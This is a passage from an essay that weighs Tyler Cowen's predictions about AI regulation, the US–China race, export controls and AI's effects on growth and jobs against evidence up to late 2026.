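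Supporters of consolidation in Washington have repeatedly tried to override, or pre-empt, state laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *The State of State AI Law*, 2025). That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

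None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out at the end of November. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

Congress may still act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for a version that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Her version matters because Democrats take control of the House in January. It would set a national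 minimum, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

Cowen was right that the state bills would create strong pressure for a federal law. Two and a half years later, there is still no such law, and the proposal under discussion might not consolidate much.

Some state rules have become lighter even without a federal law overriding them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, but federal officials can evidently put pressure on a state by suing.

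### If America slows, does China gain?

Much of Cowen's opposition to slowing AI rested on a claim about China. In FA Magazine's *The AI safety movement is dead* (2024), a reprint of his May column, he wrote that lawmakers seemed to prefer the risks of American AI to those of Chinese AI "without a U.S. counterweight". He thought China's recklessness and secrecy early in the COVID pandemic had convinced them.

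Competition with China is a reason against regulation only if regulation slows American companies enough to matter, a lead lasts long enough to be useful, and the security gained from leading outweighs the dangers of building fast with few rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects all three claims in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice".

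On the first point, Alexander estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, which amounted to a lead of one to two years. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6's training to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real cost closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the rules that campaigners were likely to want next. A 2% increase in training costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

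These figures are rough, but even if the true cost were 20%, America would still have an advantage of more than eight to one. However, Astral Codex Ten's estimate covered disclosure and testing, while Cowen mainly argued against licensing and a pause. A licensing process that delayed every new model by a year would erase a one-year lead or halve a two-year one. The China argument is therefore much stronger against slow licensing, or a pause by America alone, than against laws like SB 53. Alexander added that most people who discuss a complete pause want China to join it.

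Alexander was more worried about rules on how people use AI than about safety laws for the largest laboratories. Colorado's original law would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. He thought China had accepted that its models would be somewhat worse and hoped to win by putting them into factories, drones and schools faster. If so, Cowen's modular regulation applies to the part of the competition where China is strongest. An American hospital gains nothing from having the best model if regulators won't let its doctors use it. Cowen did say that existing regulators needed significant changes, and on Alexander's view those changes would help America's position more than blocking the safety laws would.

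According to Abiri, China's compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE, by roughly six months. But he also reports that Beijing dropped blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI, and that scholars think it made the final rules lenient to help Chinese companies keep up. Cowen could cite the decision on licensing to support his own view of it.

Abiri cites Stanford University's annual AI Index as evidence that a lead in AI is temporary. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. He concludes that countries that race accept permanent risks for a temporary advantage. But a narrow lead is also easy to lose, so the same numbers could make politicians more afraid of delay.

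The value of a lead in AI depends largely on what a country can do with it while it lasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander asked who had won the "race" for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and today every developed country has electricity. Cowen expects AI to raise growth gradually, which makes it sound more like electricity than a superweapon. On that view, being a year ahead should not matter much to the economy, and he would have to rest his case on military uses.

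Abiri fears that if a country races ahead without safeguards, its rivals will soon have the same dangerous capabilities. Alexander argues that some safety rules help protect the lead over China. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they guard their unreleased models against theft, and the precautions that keep an AI system contained can also keep out Chinese spies.

### DeepSeek and the limits on chips

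Since October 2022 the American government has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Cowen examined the effects of these controls in a January 2025 column. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released a model called V3 that came close to the best American ones. According to the column's abstract, DeepSeek used lower-quality chips and a reported $5.5 million worth of computing.

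In the excerpt on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that the limits had hampered China's use of high-quality chips in AI, which was good for American security, but had also accelerated the development of systems that did not need such chips. Those cheaper methods could put comparable AI within reach of Russia, Iran, Pakistan or even a foreign billionaire, and he thought such offshoots could be "more worrying yet" than the Chinese system. He left open whether the trade-off would prove favourable.

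The $5.5 million figure makes this spread look easier than it is, because it covers the computing for V3's final training but leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Abiri, who gives a similar figure for a DeepSeek model, says the total cost of developing it was probably much higher.

It is also unclear how much the chip limits contributed to DeepSeek's savings. Cowen himself wrote that cheaper methods were "almost certainly going to happen anyway". Alexander denied that Chinese models were more efficient and thought researchers in both countries were already looking for savings as hard as they could.

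He also thought that people who worry about losing to China should care far more about chips than about safety laws. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips. No safety law under discussion would have had nearly as large an effect. This is awkward for Cowen, who used the rivalry with China to argue against slowing down but was ambivalent about restricting chip sales, the policy that did most to preserve America's lead.

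The spread of cheap AI systems weakens part of the case for racing China. If many countries can soon copy a leading model, building it first won't keep dangerous AI from America's enemies and will only give America some time to prepare its defences. Cowen's case for an American counterweight still holds, because a country with capable rivals needs good AI of its own. Cheap copying also makes a pause in AI development harder to arrange, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind Iran or a billionaire.

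Chinese companies have also saved money through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. When they distil American models, each American advance helps them build their next system, so a pause in America would have left them with less to copy. They could still have caught up, but to get ahead they would have had to do more of the expensive work themselves. China would therefore probably gain less from an American pause than Cowen's argument suggests, at least at first.

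Cowen still saw AI development as a race after he left Bloomberg. The line under the headline of his March 2026 Free Press article, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", reads: "It's tempting for the government to put brakes on AI development. Unfortunately ..." TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that he argued against nationalising AI because private companies had built the strongest models and governments had a poor record with advanced software. That is a reasonable argument against government ownership, but it has little bearing on whether outsiders should test the companies' models.

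### Who is ahead in late 2026

In his column on the Senate forum, Cowen wrote that perhaps America would "never be able to compete with China" in assembling raw computing power. So far, America is ahead. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, puts America's share of the most advanced AI computing at about 75% and China's at 15%.

Other estimates of China's share are lower. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that five American companies together owned 71%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures by electrical power and puts China at around 11%, perhaps because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. America leads by at least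 five to one on any of these figures.

Cowen made the remark in passing, to support his case for immigration, and qualified it with "perhaps". But the United States has so much more computing power than China that a few safety tests would not erase its lead.

The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller, at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's 2026 index. Abiri had calculated that the gap was closing by about 0.6 points a month, a rate at which China would have drawn level by mid-2025. Instead, the gap was slightly wider a year later, if the two editions of the index are comparable. These percentages are hard to convert into time. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible delay for Chinese models at up to nine months.

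America tightened its export controls again on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres, so they did not have to import them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory uses. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

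The Chinese laboratory Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

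These reports are early, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, which has not happened. Cowen's view that scarcity encourages cheaper methods also has some new support. That same week Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. Even so, by late 2026 the restrictions seem to be slowing Chinese laboratories more than helping them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 without any visible loss of America's lead, as Alexander would have expected. America has not tried licensing, so Cowen's prediction about its effects is untested.

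## Economic growth and jobs

Cowen expected AI to improve very quickly but the American economy to speed up only a little. These expectations seem to conflict, because a machine that can do most of what professionals do ought to make a country much richer. Cowen argued that an economy needs many things besides intelligence, and that shortages of them would limit its growth.

### How quickly AI improved

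Cowen made the first claim in *AI is improving faster than most humans realize* (2023), two months after ChatGPT came out, warning that many people were "in for a shock". His example of fast progress was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became the best chess player ever after about four hours of playing against itself. He wrote that language models could not match that pace because they deal with more open problems and depend on continued corporate investment, but that they could improve in leaps, unlike cars, which get only slightly better each year. ChatGPT had just earned a D on an undergraduate economics exam set by his colleague Bryan Caplan. An unreleased model from Anthropic had passed a blind-graded graduate exam in law and economics.

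Cowen said he had no prediction for the rate of improvement, so his view can't be scored precisely, but he was right about the direction. The evaluator METR tracks AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of Stanford economist Charles Jones's journal article on AI and growth, cites METR's figures of 9 seconds in 2020, 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours in mid-2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software, so the results are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

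He was also right that most people would be surprised. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

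Most of the same forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Cowen had predicted this combination, though one would also expect it in the early years of a delayed boom.

### A quarter to half a point

In his August 2023 column, which he excerpted on Marginal Revolution, Cowen explained why the economy would lag. He began with the Industrial Revolution, which economic historians usually call the most important event for living standards. British growth was only about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and averaged about 2.4% in its strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. Those rates changed the country because they lasted for decades. Cowen thought they could not have been much higher because each advance depended on others. A steel factory might need a railway nearby, and a useful railway network needs companies to agree on a gauge.

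Cowen expected bottlenecks to matter more as AI improved. A bottleneck is a step that a new technology does not speed up and that therefore limits the pace of the whole process. If AI suggests many more promising drugs, for example, the queue for clinical trials may grow.

His next argument, which he credited to Garett Jones, used the rise of Asia as a precedent for AI. As Korea, China and India developed, the world gained an enormous number of potential inventors and researchers, along with bigger markets for their inventions. Yet American growth was higher on average in the 1960s than it has been more recently. Cowen reasoned that if all that extra human intelligence did not noticeably speed up the American economy, artificial intelligence might not either.

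From this he guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual American growth, and he stressed that this was a guess. He started from income per head of about $80,000. At 2% growth it becomes about $215,000 after fifty years (80,000 × 1.02⁵⁰), and at 2.5% about $275,000. The lower end of his range, 2.25%, gives about $243,000. After only ten years, the difference between 2% and 2.5% is less than $5,000 a head. An effect of this size would make Americans' grandchildren much richer, but most adults would barely notice it.

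The Asian comparison is clever but proves less than Cowen wanted. Jones points out that new ideas tend to get harder to find, so American growth might have fallen further without the new researchers. Scientists also take more than twenty years to raise and train, and then work at human speed, while a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. The British figures suggest that a bigger effect than Cowen's is possible. Growth there rose by 1.8 percentage points between the two periods, more than three times the top of his range, although the rise took most of a century.

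Cowen illustrated the extra growth by writing that it could mean curing most cancers in 30 years instead of 70 or 80, but this does not fit the estimate well. Medicine would have to advance about two and a half times as fast, whereas growth of 2.5% is only a quarter faster than growth of 2%. Both could happen if AI helped medical research far more than the rest of the economy, but Cowen expected delays in trials to be especially painful in medicine.

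### When cheap goods stop adding to growth

In autumn 2024 Cowen distinguished between organisations that can fail quickly and those that cannot. He wrote that a programming firm that ignores AI could be out of business in a year or two, while a state university can teach badly for decades. A tenured professor who refuses to use AI in class will probably keep the job, and a civil servant who does use it may simply have more free time. Cowen therefore expected AI to spread fast in some industries and very slowly in government, education, health care and charities.

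He added that success would make the fast industries a smaller part of the economy. If one sector accounts for half of all spending and grows by 10% a year while everything else stands still, it adds 5 percentage points to the economy's growth. As its products get cheaper, people may spend less on them in total. If the sector's share falls to a fifth, the same 10% growth adds only 2 points. The rest of the economy is mostly what Cowen called "AI hesitant". For example, graphic design might become almost free while Harvard's tuition went up.

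The economist Diane Coyle uses older technologies to make the same argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Electricity generation makes up only about 2% of Britain's GDP and printing 0.5%, although modern life would be impossible without them.

But a sector's share of the economy shrinks only if people do not buy much more of its product as it gets cheaper. If the price of software halves and customers buy one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half. In a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane cited Britain's textile industry in the early 1800s, where machines made cloth much cheaper, output rose dramatically and employment rose too. People may keep buying much more of some AI products as prices fall for a long time, so the shrinking share Cowen describes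 could take decades to appear in them.

### Rival estimates

Charles Jones has put the bottleneck argument into a simple model in which the economy needs both tasks that are easy to automate and tasks that are hard to automate. In the version he uses for illustration, total output is a kind of average that depends mostly on the weaker input. If the easy tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and AI makes their output unlimited, total output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its previous level. When *s* is 20%, the economy grows by only 25%. Jones notes that a desktop computer is now almost 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, but economists' productivity has not risen in proportion.

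If Cowen's guess is right and growth is half a percentage point higher each year, the economy will be about 28% larger after fifty years than it would otherwise be. In Jones's model, AI would produce that gain if it made a little over a fifth of the economy's work unlimited and left the rest unchanged.

In May 2026, a year after he left Bloomberg, Cowen estimated that 40% to 50% of American GDP would be "very slow to adjust" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). The remaining half or more could adjust faster. If AI made half of the economy's work unlimited over fifty years, output would double, adding about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. AI may never come close to that, but Cowen's estimate is also consistent with much smaller gains over a very long period.

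Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reached a far lower estimate in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, roughly 5%, by the average cost saving, about 14%. This gave a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. Cowen's range is roughly four to eight times higher. Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the 5% figure, which he based on studies of much weaker models.

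Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links, but he expects the future to fall between that and business as usual. (Anthropic approached him about a job after he had finished the article, and on 30 June he went on leave from Stanford to join the company.) Coyle describes Anthropic's scenarios for growth, which are 2.4% a year in the modest case, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. Cowen said in May that he still expected AI to lift growth from 2% to 2.5%, which is close to the modest case.

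AI research provides some evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks. Many economists thought that making researchers faster would not help much, because they would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of the work without causing such a shortage, though he accepts that computing power may still become the limit later. The finding is also weak evidence about the economy as a whole, because AI companies do not have to wait for clinical trials or get approval from a university senate.

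### Why the growth figures cannot settle it yet

Cochrane said on the podcast that AI is everywhere "except in the productivity statistics and the labor force statistics". This is evidence against the prediction that growth would explode immediately, but it does not help much in choosing between Acemoglu's estimate and Cowen's. If AI had added half a percentage point a year to growth since Cowen's column, the economy would now be only about 1.5% larger, and other changes of that size are common.

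Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that America's labour force shrank by 1 million over the year to November. That is about 0.6% of all workers, and losing them could cancel out most or all of the growth that Cowen expects from AI. On the other hand, building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone does anything useful with them, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs in November. Strong growth might therefore reflect only heavy company spending on AI.

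Factories had to rearrange their production, and sometimes move, before they got the full benefit of electric motors. Jones thinks AI's full effect on productivity may also take decades to show up.

### Freed labour

Cowen rejected the idea of mass unemployment as early as January 2023. In the column on AI experts that May, which the Star Tribune printed, he wrote that freeing up labour had been one of the main sources of material progress throughout history. He noted that America already had full employment and a remarkable amount of automation. Cowen thought less of Geoffrey Hinton's judgement because Hinton had said that AI "takes away the drudge work" and might take away more. He argued that if workers needed help, the government could extend social protections during the transition instead of stopping labour-saving inventions.

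He did not say how generous that help should be or how long it should last. In 2017 he had been more troubled by how long English workers waited to share in the gains. He did acknowledge the harm to people in the later column. He imagined an inventor whose work does three times as much good as harm, and asked how easily that person would sleep knowing about the job losses and suffering it caused.

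His forecasts for growth and jobs both assume that people will still have to do many tasks that AI cannot speed up. Those tasks keep growth moderate and people employed. If AI removed nearly all of these bottlenecks, the economy could grow much faster, but the history of displaced workers finding new jobs would be a poorer guide, because there might be little left that people could do more cheaply than machines. Anthropic's extreme scenario combines its 15.4% growth with 12% unemployment overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work.

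Jobs can also change a great deal without becoming fewer. In his April 2023 column on big business, Cowen suggested that very small firms might use AI to do the work of large ones. Cochrane similarly argues that if software can run human resources, compliance and legal work, starting a company becomes much easier. That would hurt people in those departments at large companies but help those who would rather run their own business.

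By May 2026 Cowen had become more specific about who would lose. He said at a conference in New York that AI "will change most jobs", but he still did not expect mass unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that Cowen saw the greatest danger for Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners, who had spent decades earning elite credentials. He expected the winners to be people who take the initiative and learn how AI agents work, including immigrants and workers in poorer countries. He added that people feel a loss of status more strongly than a gain.

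Cowen also said that "virtually all of us" will have radically different jobs. That seems unlikely if close to half the economy barely adjusts, but he may have been thinking of a longer period.

### What the labour market shows so far

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is not mass unemployment, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took 78,000 jobs off the figures for the two previous months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

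The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work, and Rainey thinks that happened in November. But the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 that month, to 5.5 million, so there is little sign that AI is pushing more people who want jobs out of the labour force. Pay is a bigger worry, because hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Nobody has shown that AI caused this, but Cowen's concern in 2017 was wages, and a low unemployment rate does not remove that concern.

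The best evidence of harm is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among more experienced workers.

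Cochrane suspects that many graduates have studied the wrong subjects. That could explain part of the gap, but a general slump in graduate hiring could not easily do so, because the comparison is with other people of the same age. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers in America and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But they date the start of these effects to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so something else may have contributed.

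AI's total effect on jobs still looks small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, reported that Goldman Sachs estimated AI was eliminating a net 11,000 American jobs a month, down from 16,000 two months before. At that rate, AI would eliminate about 130,000 jobs a year in a labour force of more than 170 million.

So far, Cowen is right about mass unemployment, but the evidence does not support his prediction about elite professionals. The people falling behind are beginners in jobs such as software development and customer service. Jason Furman (2026) offers a likely reason in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He was a junior member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton and its chair under President Obama. He thinks AI could do 95% of the first job, which was mostly analysis and writing, but could not do the second,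 because a chair spends the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

Law firm partners are in a similar position. They bring in clients and reassure them, while junior lawyers do much of the research and drafting. Cowen expects charisma and personal contact to become more valuable, which should help many of the partners he thinks are in danger. But if firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually have trouble finding partners.

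### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Cowen signed it, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported, and the signatories soon numbered nearly 2,000. They wrote that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could bring both large gains in living standards and "large-scale job displacement". They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these changes and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

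Less than two months earlier, Cowen had told his New York audience that there would be no mass unemployment. The two positions are compatible, since the signatories wrote only that displacement could happen, and someone who thinks it unlikely may still want to prepare for it. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is harder to reconcile with his half-point forecast. A person can hold both by treating the larger transformation as a possibility and the half point as the best guess, but in 2023 Cowen had used the Industrial Revolution to show that even the greatest changes come slowly. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers had given societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years.

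The call for guardrails departs further from the column. Cochrane ridiculed the idea of officials steering a technology before they know what it will do, and he was glad nobody had done this to the steam engine. Cowen had said much the same about the printing press. Cowen's signature suggests that he now sees more need to prepare, but it does not show what he would support. Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, held back because he wanted to know exactly what the actions were. The wording could cover both the help for workers between jobs that Cowen had suggested in 2023 and the licensing system he had opposed.
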